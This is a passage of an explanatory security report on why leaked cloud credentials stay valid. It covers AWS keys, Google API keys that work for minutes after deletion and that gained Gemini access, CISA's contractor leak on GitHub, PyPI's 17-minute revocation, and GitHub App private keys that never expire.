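Truffle Security says so many leaked keys still work because the typical one gives access to an abandoned experiment that costs its owner little or nothing, so the owner has no reason to replace the key. Median spending in July 2026 was three cents across the 1,059 accounts whose spending the company could read.

A three-cent bill fits this explanation well. People often discover forgotten accounts through an unexpected charge, and few would notice one this small. As long as the card on file still works, AWS has no reason to suspend the account for unpaid bills.

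However, the figures don't show that low spending causes keys to survive. To show that, Truffle Security would need to compare accounts whose keys still work with accounts whose owners revoked them, but it used the leaked keys to look up the spending, which is impossible with a revoked key. Most accounts with leaked keys may cost only a few cents, even those whose owners dealt with the leak in an hour, because many people open an AWS account to follow a course or try out an idea.

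The sample also includes only accounts whose keys were allowed to read spending, about 11% of the working keys. These keys probably had unusually broad permissions. Large companies are more likely to restrict what each key can see, so their accounts may be missing.

The quarantine may also keep some bills low, because it stops thieves from using a leaked key to start new machines, one of the quickest ways to run up a large charge. This protects the owner, but a large charge is also what would most likely make an inattentive owner check the account.

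Low spending can't explain every case. Fifty of the 1,059 accounts spent more than $1,000 in July, and nine spent more than $10,000. Together the accounts spent $420,631, an average of nearly $400, so a small number of them spent almost all of the money. Somebody presumably checks a $10,000 bill, yet the leaked keys to those accounts still worked. The likelier reasons at those companies are the ones GitGuardian found, such as not knowing which programs depend on the key or being afraid to break them.

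The figures for budget alerts, which AWS customers can set to warn them when spending passes a chosen amount, are harder to interpret. Of the working keys, 2,754 could be used to check whether the account had an alert. Only 262 accounts, or 9.5%, had one, and the median alert was set at $8.

This means most of these owners wouldn't hear about a thief's spending until the bill arrived. It doesn't show that alerts get keys revoked, since the 262 accounts with an alert also had working leaked keys. Spending triggers the alerts, and a thief who only copies stored files may cost the owner almost nothing. An alert also only sends a message, so the spending continues until somebody acts.

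A forgotten experiment that costs three cents a month can still leave its owner with a large bill if someone steals the key. Ichino writes that a thief with a powerful key can run up thousands of dollars in charges very quickly, and that AWS may not cancel the debt. If AWS has already cancelled one such bill for a customer, it almost always refuses to cancel a second.

Revoking the key would remove that risk and disrupt almost nothing, because an abandoned experiment has no customers. AWS stops accepting a deleted key within seconds. But the owner would have to remember that the account exists, recover the password and find the right page, all for an account that has never caused trouble. For most accounts in Truffle Security's sample, that small effort is probably a bigger obstacle than fear of an outage.

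## Google: deleted keys that went on working

In May 2026 a security company reported that deleted Google API keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, compared with seconds at AWS, although Google tells customers that a deleted key no longer works. Three months earlier, researchers had shown that old Google keys, which developers had published on Google's advice, could give access to private data held by Gemini.

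### How long the deleted keys worked

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) describes ten trials he ran for Aikido Security. In each trial, the team created a key, deleted it, and then sent Google three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. They measured the propagation delay as the time from deletion to the last request that Google accepted.

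The deleted keys kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Requests failed at an uneven rate, with 79% succeeding one minute after deletion in one trial and only 5% in another. The team checked again a few weeks later and saw the same behaviour, so a temporary network fault is an unlikely cause. PPC Land (2026) dates the trials to early May, but Aikido published on 21 May, after the second check, which suggests that the trials took place earlier.

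The 23-minute delay was the longest in only ten trials. If every deletion behaves alike, there is a one in eleven chance that an eleventh would take longer than all ten. The team may also have missed the end of some delays because it sent requests slowly. If only one request in a thousand still succeeded, a tester sending four a second would see a success about every four minutes and might stop too soon. Leon says he can't tell whether faster requests would have lengthened the delay. The team also tested only newly created keys, so keys that have been in use for years might take longer to stop working. Leon advises owners to assume that a leaked key works for 30 minutes after they delete it.

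The ten trials ran from a home connection on the East Coast of the United States. The team then ran five more, sending requests with the same deleted key from machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the United States succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was 22% from Southeast Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon can't explain the difference from outside Google, since Google may not send a request from Singapore to a server in Singapore.

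### Why servers disagree about a deleted key

If each of Google's servers had to consult one central record before answering, requests would take longer, and a fault in that record could stop every service at once. Large services therefore usually give their servers copies of the information they need. Leon's results fit the following sequence, though he couldn't observe Google's machines directly:

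1. The owner deletes the key, and Google removes it from her list and from its main record.
2. The change travels to the servers that check keys. Some receive it within seconds, while others go on using an old copy.
3. Google sends each incoming request to one of these servers. A server with the new list refuses the key, and a server with the old list accepts it.
4. A thief whose request fails can simply try again and may reach a server with the old list.
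5. The key stops working when the last server has the new list.

Engineers call such a system eventually consistent, meaning that all the copies will agree in the end but may differ for a while. A delay in changing a project's display name does little harm, but a delay in revoking someone's access matters more.

At the tested rate, a thief could send 2,880 to 4,800 requests during a 16-minute delay. Google would accept roughly 1,400 to 2,350 of them at the 49% success rate from the regional trials, or about 630 to 1,060 at the 22% rate. These estimates are rough because they combine two experiments, and a thief could send requests much faster. A single successful request may be enough to copy a file.

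The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports a Reddit user's claim that a stolen key ran up $82,314 in two days on an account that normally spent $180 a month. At that rate, about $1,700 an hour, a deleted key that kept working for 16 minutes would add about $460 to the bill.

An owner can't easily tell when a deleted key has stopped working. When the team deleted a key, Google's website displayed the message "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." Google offers no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished. Testing the key may also mislead the owner. If 22% of requests still succeeded and each went to a random server, five tests would all fail 29% of the time.

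Google provides a graph of requests for each key, which shows whether anybody is still using a deleted key successfully. But it groups refused requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label, so the owner can't tell a thief's failed attempts from those of an old program still using a key she deleted last year. Leon suspects that Google keeps track of deleted keys because customers can restore them.

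### Faster credentials, and tokens that nobody can recall

Leon also tested two other kinds of Google credential. Keys for service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, stopped working about five seconds after deletion. A newer type of Gemini key took about a minute. He compared these results with Eduard Agavriloae's research on AWS. *Googlevi API ključevi ostaju aktivni i do pola sata nakon brisanja*, an article in the Croatian computing magazine Mreža, dates that research to December 2025.

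| Credential | How long it worked after deletion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google standard API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Ten trials |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon's test, number of trials not given |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon's test, number of trials not given |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae's research, as Leon reports it |

PPC Land calculates that Google's longest delay was about 345 times that of AWS, but a thief could do more during the AWS delay. Agavriloae found that four seconds were enough to create new credentials with a deleted AWS access key, and those would outlast the old key. A thief probably can't do this with a standard Google key. As Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains, such a key identifies a project and not a caller, so Google can't use it to check whether the caller has permission for an action.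 Access through the key should therefore end when the deletion reaches the last server.

Google's delay also defeats one way services can limit leaks, which is to create a key for a single task and delete it afterwards. A key created for a two-minute task may be usable for 25 minutes.

Some credentials aren't kept in a list that a server can check. Instead, the issuer of a signed token writes into it which account it belongs to, what the holder may do, and when it expires. Any server that knows the issuer's public key, a published value for checking signatures, can verify the token by itself, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But nobody tells the server if the issuer or the owner later wants to cancel the token, so it usually works until it expires. If a thief copies a one-hour token ten minutes after it is issued, he can use it for another 50 minutes, however quickly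 the owner notices.

An issuer can send its servers a list of cancelled tokens, but each server then needs an up-to-date copy, so the propagation delay returns. It can also replace the key that signs the tokens, but this disables every token signed with the old key, including those of honest users. Most issuers instead make signed tokens expire quickly. Even if it can't be revoked, a five-minute token would stop working sooner than any of the ten keys that Aikido deleted.

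Signed tokens may also complicate Leon's five-second figure for service accounts. A program commonly exchanges its service account key for an access token that lasts about an hour, and deleting the key doesn't normally cancel tokens already issued. Leon doesn't describe this test in detail, so the five seconds may only be the time Google needs to stop issuing new tokens.

### Whether the delay is acceptable

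Aikido reported the delay to Google before publishing, and Google closed the report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google to regard the delay as a known property of the system, not a security problem. Constantinescu, in *Deleted Google API keys may remain active for 23 minutes*, adds that Google considered a fix infeasible. On 22 May 2026, the day after Aikido published, Google reopened the report and gave it top priority (P0). Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix since then, so Leon's advice to allow 30 minutes still seems sensible.

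Google had some reason to accept a delay. Copying the list makes checks fast and keeps services running through faults, and customers would notice slow maps or an outage much sooner than a slow deletion. The delay is also short compared with the time many leaked keys have already been public. For a key leaked a year ago, another 16 minutes adds about 0.003% to the period in which a thief could have used it.

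That comparison is less reassuring for an owner who deletes a key because she sees somebody using it. The thief is already active during those 16 minutes, and an automated program can copy a lot of data in that time.

Leon objects that a shorter delay must be possible, because Google already revokes service account keys and newer Gemini keys much faster at the same scale. His evidence shows that Google can build a faster system, but not that it could easily move the old keys onto it. Developers have put standard keys into many websites and apps, and changing how Google checks them could break services that have worked for years.

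His objection to the deletion message is harder to answer. Without changing any server, Google could warn owners that a deleted key may work for another half hour. An owner who knew this might switch off the affected service in the meantime, as Constantinescu recommends, though neither he nor Leon measured whether that takes effect sooner than deleting the key.

Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, a column for SecurityWeek, proposes a common standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". The newer Gemini keys come close to meeting it even if "dying" doesn't count. Standard keys could qualify only as "dying", which means a thief can still use them.

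### How public keys gained access to Gemini

Google designed its standard keys to identify which customer to bill. If the online shop shows a Google map on its contact page, anyone can read the key in the page, because Google told developers to paste it there. In its checklist for Firebase, a set of tools for building apps, Google wrote that API keys are not secrets. An owner could limit a key to particular websites or Google services, but keys had neither limit by default.

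Each key belongs to a project, which groups a customer's Google services and their billing. An unrestricted key works for every service in the project that accepts such keys, including services that someone switches on later. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, Truffle Security, February 2026) shows how an old map key can gain access to Gemini this way. Suppose the shop's developer created an unrestricted map key in 2022, when someone who copied it could do little more than use the shop's map allowance. In 2025 a colleague switches on Gemini in the same project to try writing product descriptions. The map key then works for Gemini too, so anyone who has copied it from the contact page can read files the colleague uploaded and run up charges for AI use.

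Nobody changed the key, and Google sent no warning to the developer or the colleague. Even if the shop had closed the web page years ago, anyone with an old copy of the key would have gained the same access as long as the key remained valid.

Truffle Security searched for such keys in a large public archive of web pages collected in November 2025 and found 2,863 live ones. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service for developers existed. The archive covers only part of the web, and Truffle Security later found tens of thousands of live Google keys in public code. The Hacker News reports that the security company Quokka found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but it doesn't report how many could access Gemini.

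Google at first classed this as intended behaviour, and there is a case for that view. The project's owner had switched on Gemini and left the key unrestricted, although Google recommended limits and displayed a warning about unauthorised use. A key restricted to Maps never gained access to Gemini. Leon replies that the owner had followed Google's instructions at the time, and that the key became a secret only afterwards. The key on Google's own website supports him, because a small shop could hardly have foreseen the effect if Google's staff didn't. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December 2025, after Truffle Security sent it examples from Google's own sites.

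An expiry date would have disabled the keys of forgotten websites before Gemini arrived. But a shop that still used its map would have replaced the expired key, and under the old default the new key would also have been unrestricted.

It is unclear how much thieves exploited the change. When The Hacker News reported the problem, nobody knew whether anyone had. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) later described owners who received unexpected bills, including a Canadian small business charged $10,000 and a developer who reported a bill of $1 million. These are the victims' own accounts, and they don't show whether the thieves took old map keys or keys that the owners had created for Gemini and then leaked.

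### What Google changed

Google has since restricted which keys Gemini accepts:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google begins blocking keys that it finds in public from using Gemini |
| 7 May 2026 | Gemini blocks unrestricted keys that have been dormant for "an extended period" |
| 28 May 2026 | Google's AI Studio, where developers create Gemini keys, begins issuing only a new type, the authorization key |
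| 19 June 2026 | Gemini refuses all unrestricted keys |
| September 2026 (planned) | Gemini refuses all standard keys |

Abbi Labs, a company that scans websites for leaked keys, gives the date for AI Studio in its guide *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026). Google (2026) announced the June change on its customer forum. According to Truffle Security, Google by then also required customers to choose at least one service when they created a key through its main cloud website. In April, Google Cloud still described new keys as unrestricted by default.

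The May block might not affect the shop's map key, because every visit to the contact page uses that key. The June change does affect it, because that change depends on the key's settings, not on how often the key is used.

Google also alerted owners who ignore email by making some requests with unrestricted keys fail temporarily before the June deadline, as one customer reported in the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*. Anyone whose program still uses Gemini would notice the failures and could fix them by adding a restriction to the key. Owners who never used their keys for Gemini wouldn't notice, but they lose nothing when the access ends.

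Authorization keys belong to a service account, so Google can check what the caller is allowed to do. They work only for Gemini by default, and Google says in its documentation that it can quickly block any that leak. They appear to be the newer Gemini keys that Leon tested. If so, switching to them also cuts the time a deleted key keeps working from about 16 minutes to one.

In *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, another thread on a Google forum, a developer complained that Google's own software tools rejected the new keys and asked for the old kind back. The reply was that AI Studio would issue only the new ones. On 7 September 2026, Google's documentation still described the September cut-off as a future change, and it is unclear whether Google has carried it out.

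Google's new rules block unrestricted keys from Gemini, but a standard key without restrictions can still work for other services that accept one. If Google adds another sensitive service that accepts standard keys, a forgotten map key could gain access to that service as soon as somebody switches it on. Leon wanted Google to check existing keys and warn the owners of those at risk, though he conceded that this would be a monumental task. Owners can reduce the risk in their own projects by limiting each key to the services it needs and deleting the keys they no longer use. Truffle Security advises starting with the oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those when Google still told them it was safe.

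## The US cyber agency CISA: days from warning to revocation

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises US government bodies and companies on protecting their computer systems. In May 2026 it learned that one of its contractors had published credentials for CISA's own systems on GitHub. The repository went offline the same day, but two of the most powerful credentials worked for another two to six days, and some others for longer. Revocation took days even though CISA, unlike many owners of leaked keys, knew about the leak, employed security specialists and soon faced questions from Congress.

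### From the upload to the takedown

On 13 November 2025 an employee of Nightwing, a government contractor, created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" from a personal account. CISA later explained that the employee had copied the agency's build and deployment files there to set up cloud systems independently. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys suspected that the employee was using GitHub to move files between a work laptop and a home computer. Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that the employee had also switched off push protection.

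The repository held plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems and administrator keys to three accounts on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud set aside for US government work. Some of these credentials had been public for much less than six months. Dylan Ayrey, who created the TruffleHog scanner, told Krebs on Security that the worst leaks seemed to date from late April 2026.

GitGuardian's scanner detected the leak before any of the company's staff did. According to GitGuardian, it had sent nine automatic emails by 13 May to the contractor who made the uploads. Because the emails went to the contractor, CISA probably didn't know about them, although Krebs on Security reported in July that the agency had ignored them.

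Guillaume Valadon, who handled the case at GitGuardian, wrote that leaving such emails unanswered is "how a one-day incident becomes a six-month exposure". But a prompt answer might not have limited this exposure to a day. The Stack reports seven attempts to reach the account holder over two months, which suggests that the warnings began around March, when the repository was already four months old.

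Valadon's team looked through the files on 14 May and at first took them for a hoax. They reported the leak to CERT/CC, a centre that collects reports of software flaws, and received only an automatic reply. On Friday 15 May, with the weekend approaching, the team asked Krebs for help and reached CISA directly at about 4 p.m. Central European time.

The repository almost certainly went offline on Friday 15 May, the date GitGuardian and CISA both give. Ayrey, in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, gives 18 May, the day Krebs on Security published its first article, but that article already described the repository as gone. The hour is less clear. GitGuardian gives 6 p.m. US Eastern time, nearly 32 hours after its first report, but the figure in its headline is 26 hours. That figure would be correct if the repository went offline at 6 p.m. Central European time, which is noon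 in Washington.

### What still worked after the takedown

CISA revoked the contractor's access, saved a copy of the repository and took its development environment offline, but these steps did not disable all the leaked credentials. Caturegli found that the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours.

Truffle Security, Ayrey's company, found that a more sensitive key in the repository still worked on 20 May. It was the private key of a GitHub App, a program that an organisation installs on its GitHub account. The key gave access to read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations and change the settings of its repositories. Krebs told CISA that day, and by 21 May GitHub no longer accepted the key.

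| Credential | Last known to work | Known to be dead by | Time valid after CISA's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud administrator keys | About 17 May | Shortly afterwards | About 2 days |
| GitHub App private key | 20 May | 21 May | 5 to 6 days |
| Tokens for other companies' services | 21 May | 9 July | 6 to 55 days |

According to Ayrey's headline, the GitHub App key stayed valid for two days after the Krebs article. It stayed valid for at least five days after CISA learned of the leak. On 22 May, Krebs on Security reported that CISA was still replacing many of the leaked credentials. CISA wrote on 9 July that it had since rotated all of them, but did not say when it rotated the last one.

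Truffle Security's tests were incomplete. The issuing service had already stopped accepting one set of credentials, probably because CISA had replaced them. Other credentials belonged to systems behind firewalls. More keys may therefore have survived the first week than the table shows.

After the takedown, Truffle Security reconstructed the repository from GitHub's public records. Ayrey told Krebs on Security that criminals watch the same public feed of uploads. Anyone who had saved the files could have used the GitHub App key for at least five days after the takedown, including for two days after the Krebs article described their contents.

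CISA says its logs show that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. This can't be literally true, because Caturegli and Truffle Security both used some of them to test whether they worked. CISA may not have counted the researchers' tests, but it doesn't say so.

### Where the days went

During the response delay, the owner has to learn of the leak, identify each credential, find out what depends on it, and revoke it with the company that issued it.

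Valadon reported the leak to CERT/CC on Thursday, but CISA only heard about it through direct contact on Friday, about a day later. CISA blames its own reporting channels for the delay. The form Valadon's team used was for flaws in other organisations' products, and CISA had no obvious route for reports about its own systems.

The credentials were hard to identify. The GitHub App key was among dozens of similar files, and scanners could detect that it was a private key but not what it gave access to. A token for the security company CrowdStrike was inside several layers of encoding, so ordinary scanners either missed it or couldn't determine whose it was.

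An owner can avoid this search by replacing every credential in the affected accounts, whether or not it appears in the leak. CISA eventually did this for every environment where the contractor had been an administrator. This method covers keys that no scanner recognises, but the owner has many more credentials to replace.

CISA attributes the slow rotation to the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners, but doesn't say which connections caused delays. A credential shared with a partner may be slow to replace because both sides have to change it at the same time.

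Ayrey counted more than ten different procedures at six or more suppliers, including AWS, GitHub, CrowdStrike and JFrog, which makes software for storing program packages. Six of the leaked JFrog tokens had expiry dates, ranging from November 2026 to April 2027. If CISA had done nothing, these tokens would have worked for another six to eleven months.

Ten procedures go faster if different people carry them out at once, but that requires a plan. CISA had none for leaks involving GitHub or cloud services, so its staff had to write one while the keys were still live, as CyberScoop's *CISA looks to remedy ailments from big May credential leak* also reports. Valadon advises deciding before a leak who will revoke the keys and who will talk to GitHub, and practising how to replace credentials.

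### Whether fear of an outage explains the delay

In The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), GitGuardian explains why companies leave leaked keys in place. A security engineer can see that a key is live and dangerous but usually can't tell which services will fail without it. The developers who might know are busy, and an alert that gives only a file name and credential type leaves them to investigate, so they put it aside. In a large organisation, one team watches the code, another manages accounts and a third runs the system that stores credentials. Each team knows only part of what depends on the key, and no one is clearly responsible for it.

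Teams are more afraid to revoke a key when they don't know what will break, especially if the key has been copied to many places. GitGuardian adds that some older systems can't use short-lived credentials.

Fear of an outage doesn't explain CISA's delay well. The agency took its whole development environment offline as soon as it understood the leak, so it had already accepted the kind of interruption that GitGuardian says teams fear. Revoking keys used only in that environment would have caused no further disruption. The fear may have delayed revocation of credentials that partners or working systems relied on, but CISA hasn't said which those were.

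Lack of knowledge fits the delay better. CISA knew from 15 May that the repository had leaked, and it had a copy, yet the GitHub App key worked for five more days. CISA revoked the key less than a day after Truffle Security explained what it could do. CISA may have been about to revoke it anyway. If not, probably nobody at the agency had recognised the key or understood its importance.

Divided responsibility may have contributed too. The contractor presumably knew best what the files were for, and CISA had just cut off the contractor's access. That was a sensible precaution, but it may have removed the quickest source of answers.

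Several critics pointed to staffing. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of the second Trump administration, and Senator Maggie Hassan raised the losses in a letter to its acting director on 19 May. A smaller team would plausibly take longer to work through ten procedures, particularly over a weekend. CISA didn't mention staffing in its account, and nobody has shown that the agency would have revoked the keys sooner with the employees it had lost.

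GitGuardian tells teams to revoke a leaked key last, and AWS does the same in its notices to owners. That order would not have helped with CISA's most dangerous keys. GitGuardian recommends revoking exposed Google Cloud keys immediately, which seems the better rule for CISA's AWS keys too.

CISA was still quicker than most owners of leaked credentials. In Leon's study, three-quarters of the leaked credentials still worked after a month, and GitGuardian praised the agency for moving fast. CISA's main shortcoming was the large difference in how quickly it dealt with the repository and the credentials.

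### A token revoked in 17 minutes

In June 2024 the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, dealt with an equally dangerous leak in 17 minutes. Researchers at JFrog had found a GitHub token belonging to Ee Durbin, a PyPI administrator. Durbin (2024) explains in *Incident Report* that the token gave administrator access to the repositories of both PyPI and the Python language. Someone who stole it might have been able to tamper with software that many programs use.

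JFrog sent its warning to PyPI's security address and to Durbin, so it reached the token's owner straight away. The warning concerned one credential from one provider, and JFrog had already worked out what it could do. Because the token belonged to one person, few programs are likely to have depended on it. The warning to CISA took a day to arrive, and the agency then had to work out much of this itself for dozens of credentials.

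The token had been in a publicly available software package since 3 March 2023, almost 16 months before JFrog discovered it. Durbin found no sign that anyone had misused it. A 90-day expiry date would have removed far more risk than any improvement on the 17-minute response.

PyPI also depended on somebody reading the message, whereas certificate authorities can revoke a certificate without waiting for its owner. In its study of leaked private keys, GitGuardian could identify the organisation behind only about half of the affected certificates. After three weeks of mostly unanswered emails, it sent 2,200 certificates to the authorities, with proof that each key had leaked. The authorities revoked most of them within 48 hours, about as long as CISA took to revoke its AWS keys. SC Media reports that 97% were eventually dealt with.

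Böck explains in a newsletter that an industry rule gives certificate authorities 24 hours to revoke a certificate once its key is compromised. They must do this even if a website will show an error as a result, so they don't need to know which websites will be affected. AWS and GitHub have no such rule for their customers' keys.

Even this rule applies only if somebody reports the leak. In GitGuardian's certificate study, Ferry and Valadon (2026) matched the leaked keys to nearly 140,000 past and present certificates and found that certificate authorities had revoked only 80.

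## GitHub: expiring tokens and App keys that never expire

When GitHub finds one of its own tokens in public code, it revokes the token without waiting for the owner or an outside report. It does not do this for GitHub App private keys, which never expire. Hundreds of these keys have leaked and still work, according to *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026).

### How long each credential lasts

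A developer who wants a script to use GitHub on her behalf can create a personal access token to use in place of her password. The older "classic" type can open every repository she has access to, while she can limit the newer "fine-grained" type to particular repositories and actions. GitHub Apps are meant for programs that work for an organisation rather than one person. They use a private key to obtain short-lived tokens.

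The lifetimes below come from GitHub's documentation. Its list of credentials leaves out the App private key, which has a page of its own.

| Credential | Lifetime | Does a year without use end it? | Does appearing in public code end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Long-lived, with an optional expiry date | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to a year, or no expiry date | Yes | Yes |
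| OAuth app token, which lets an outside service act for a user | Long-lived | Yes | Yes |
| SSH key, which connects a user's computer to GitHub | Long-lived | Yes | Not listed |
| Deploy key, an SSH key for a single repository | Long-lived | Not listed | Not listed |
| App user token, which lets an App act for a user | 8 hours by default | Expires first | Yes |
| App installation token, which lets an App act as itself | 1 hour | Expires first | Yes |
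| App private key | No expiry date | No | No |

Personal access tokens had no expiry dates until GitHub announced them in July 2021 in *Expiration options for personal access tokens*. GitHub now strongly recommends setting one and emails the owner as the date approaches. Owners can still choose a token that never expires, according to *Managing your personal access tokens*, unless their organisation has set a maximum lifetime. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, limits these tokens to 90 days, as it explains in *Automated PAT Expiration*.

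The rule about unused tokens works even if the owner has forgotten the token, as long as nothing else uses it. GitHub doesn't say whether a security company's test of a leaked token counts as use.

A personal access token also loses access to a repository when its creator does. When an employee leaves, this cuts off forgotten scripts, but also scripts the organisation still needs. GitHub therefore recommends Apps for long-lived integrations. An App's key isn't tied to any one employee, so it can stay valid after the only person who knew where the copies were has left.

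### Tokens that GitHub revokes itself

GitHub automatically revokes valid personal access tokens, OAuth tokens and App tokens that someone uploads to a public repository, as it explains in *Token expiration and revocation*. Anyone who finds a leaked token, on GitHub or elsewhere, can also submit it to GitHub without logging in, and GitHub will revoke it. The risk of abuse is small because people can only submit tokens they already have.

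Unlike AWS, GitHub has accepted that revoking a leaked credential will sometimes break a customer's program.

Automatic revocation seems to work. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that Truffle Security's scan of The Stack v3 found only 260 live GitHub tokens, compared with 6,819 AWS access keys, about 26 times as many. Nobody knows how many of each had originally leaked, and push protection keeps many GitHub tokens out of public code in the first place, so automatic revocation can't explain the whole difference. It is also unclear how the 260 escaped revocation.

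GitHub doesn't automatically revoke App private keys when it finds them, and they aren't among the five types of credential that anyone can submit for revocation. Someone who finds a leaked App key has to track down the owner and ask them to revoke it.

### The private key behind the one-hour token

An App gets access in five steps:

1. A developer registers the App and generates a pair of matching keys. She downloads the private key, which signs messages, and GitHub keeps only the public key, which checks the signatures.
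2. An organisation installs the App and decides which repositories it may use and what it may do there.
3. When the App needs access, its software writes a short statement of which App it is and signs the statement with the private key.
4. GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation token. The token expires after one hour and can't do more than the organisation has allowed.
5. When the token expires, the software signs a new statement and gets another token. The programming toolkits that GitHub provides do this automatically.

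Anyone who has the private key can repeat the last three steps for as long as the key is valid. Suppose the online shop uses an App to publish new versions of its website. If an installation token ends up in a public log, it stops working within an hour. If the private key leaks, a thief can get a new token every hour, and Mascellino notes that nobody can tell these tokens from the App's own. By September 2026, a thief could have used a key that leaked at the end of 2020 to get more than 50,000 one-hour tokens in a row.

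The tokens' short lifetime is still useful because an App may pass them to several machines, any of which might log them, while the private key only needs to be in one place. GitHub suggests keeping the key in a key vault, a storage service that can sign with the key but never reveals it. An attacker who broke into the App's server could then obtain tokens while he had access, but he couldn't copy the key. If the key is in the server's settings, he can copy it and keep creating tokens after the owner has removed his access to the server. Identity federation would remove the need to store a key.

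An App that acts for a user gets an eight-hour token, and it can also renew its access with a refresh token that lasts six months. If the owner abandons the App and nobody uses the refresh token, the App's access on the user's behalf ends within six months, but its private key keeps working.

Large customers can't rely on GitHub's emergency measures to stop such an App either. In a major incident, some of these customers can delete all their users' tokens and SSH keys at once, but this doesn't affect installation tokens. GitHub warns that the deletion will probably break automated programs and that repairs could take months.

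### GitGuardian's test of leaked App keys

GitGuardian began with more than 500,000 RSA private keys from its collection of public leaks. RSA is a common method of signing and encrypting data, so a key may belong to a website, a server or an App, and nothing in the key shows which. To test a key against GitHub, the company also needed the App's ID, which identifies the App in the signed statement. It found 4,802 keys in files that concerned GitHub and contained an App ID. Of these, 474 still worked, and they belonged to 440 Apps.

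The true number of live leaked App keys is probably higher, because GitGuardian couldn't test a key that leaked without the App's ID. GitHub could identify such a key by its fingerprint, a short code derived from the key pair, which GitHub already calculates so that owners can check which key they have. It could calculate the fingerprint of any private key in public code and look for a match among its Apps, but its pages on revocation and App keys don't mention such a check.

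About 10% of the 4,802 keys that GitGuardian tested still worked. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 64% in its retest of credentials from 2022, because GitGuardian had confirmed that those credentials were valid at the start. The 4,802 were keys that might have belonged to Apps, and nobody had confirmed that they ever worked. Some were probably examples, or belonged to something else described in the same file.

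The share that worked at the start can make a large difference. In the first quarter of 2026 GitGuardian found almost 2,000 leaked credentials for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and only 28% were valid when they leaked, according to Valadon's *Real Tales Of Publicly Leaked Kubernetes Secrets*. The effect on the App keys would be as follows:

| If this share of the 4,802 keys worked when they leaked | Number of working keys at the start | Share of those that still work |
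|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,802 | 10% |
| 28% | about 1,345 | 35% |
| 15% | about 720 | 66% |

App keys may therefore survive about as often as GitGuardian's other credentials, or much less often. The keys also leaked in different years, so even the correct share of keys still valid wouldn't be a survival rate for any fixed period.

The study gives more detail on what the surviving keys could do. About 72% of the 440 Apps could read private code, 207 could change it, 98 could control workflows (the automatic jobs that GitHub runs for a repository), and 44 could administer an entire organisation. These groups overlap because an App can have several permissions.

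GitGuardian found that 59% of the Apps had only one installation and concluded that most were internal tools that are easy to forget. That is plausible, but a company may also depend every day on an App it has installed only once. The 59% doesn't show why these keys survived, because the published figures include no comparison with Apps whose owners had revoked their keys.

An App's key should be easier to revoke when the App has only one installation, because the organisation that owns the App is usually also the only one using it. In January 2024, the key leaked for an App with many installations, Access Tokens for GitHub Actions. About 300 organisations had installed it, including the defence contractor Sierra Nevada Corp, and the key could be used to change their code. They could have uninstalled the App, but only its maintainer could replace the key. The maintainer did so after a warning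 from GitGuardian.

### Crusher.dev and the CDC

Crusher.dev was a framework for testing software. The key to its GitHub App leaked in 2020 and still worked in September 2026, although nobody had maintained the project for three years.

The key still worked because nothing had happened that would normally disable it. It had no expiry date, and GitHub doesn't revoke App keys for appearing in public code or going unused. The App had no monthly bill, so it couldn't be shut off for nonpayment. The end of the project didn't disable the key either, because GitHub checks it, not Crusher.dev. That left the maintainers to revoke it, and they had no reason to look at the App's settings once they had moved on.

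The key had already been public for roughly three years when work on the project stopped, so abandonment alone doesn't explain why it wasn't revoked. The maintainers may never have known about the leak, or they may have thought removing the key from the code was enough.

Crusher.dev's former users can protect themselves by uninstalling the App. The key would still be valid, but it would no longer give access to their repositories. Organisations that tried the App once and forgot about it are the least likely to uninstall it, and their private code remains exposed to theft.

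In April 2025 a key to a private App owned by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, leaked in a repository in the agency's official GitHub organisation. The App could change two private repositories. One of them appeared to connect the CDC's code to its systems on Azure, so GitGuardian thought a thief might have been able to run programs on those systems. The company didn't touch the repository to check.

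GitGuardian reported the leak on 4 September 2026 through the disclosure website of the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. The key was revoked two weeks later, on 18 September. CISA took only five to six days to revoke its own leaked App key, though it also had journalists asking questions. Mascellino doesn't explain what happened during the two weeks.

The CDC's key was both public and valid for about 17 months, and the response to GitGuardian's report accounted for less than 3% of that time. If the key had expired a year after its creation, it would have stopped working by April 2026 at the latest, at least four months before the report. If the developer had uploaded a personal access token instead, GitHub would have revoked it automatically.

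### Whether App keys should expire

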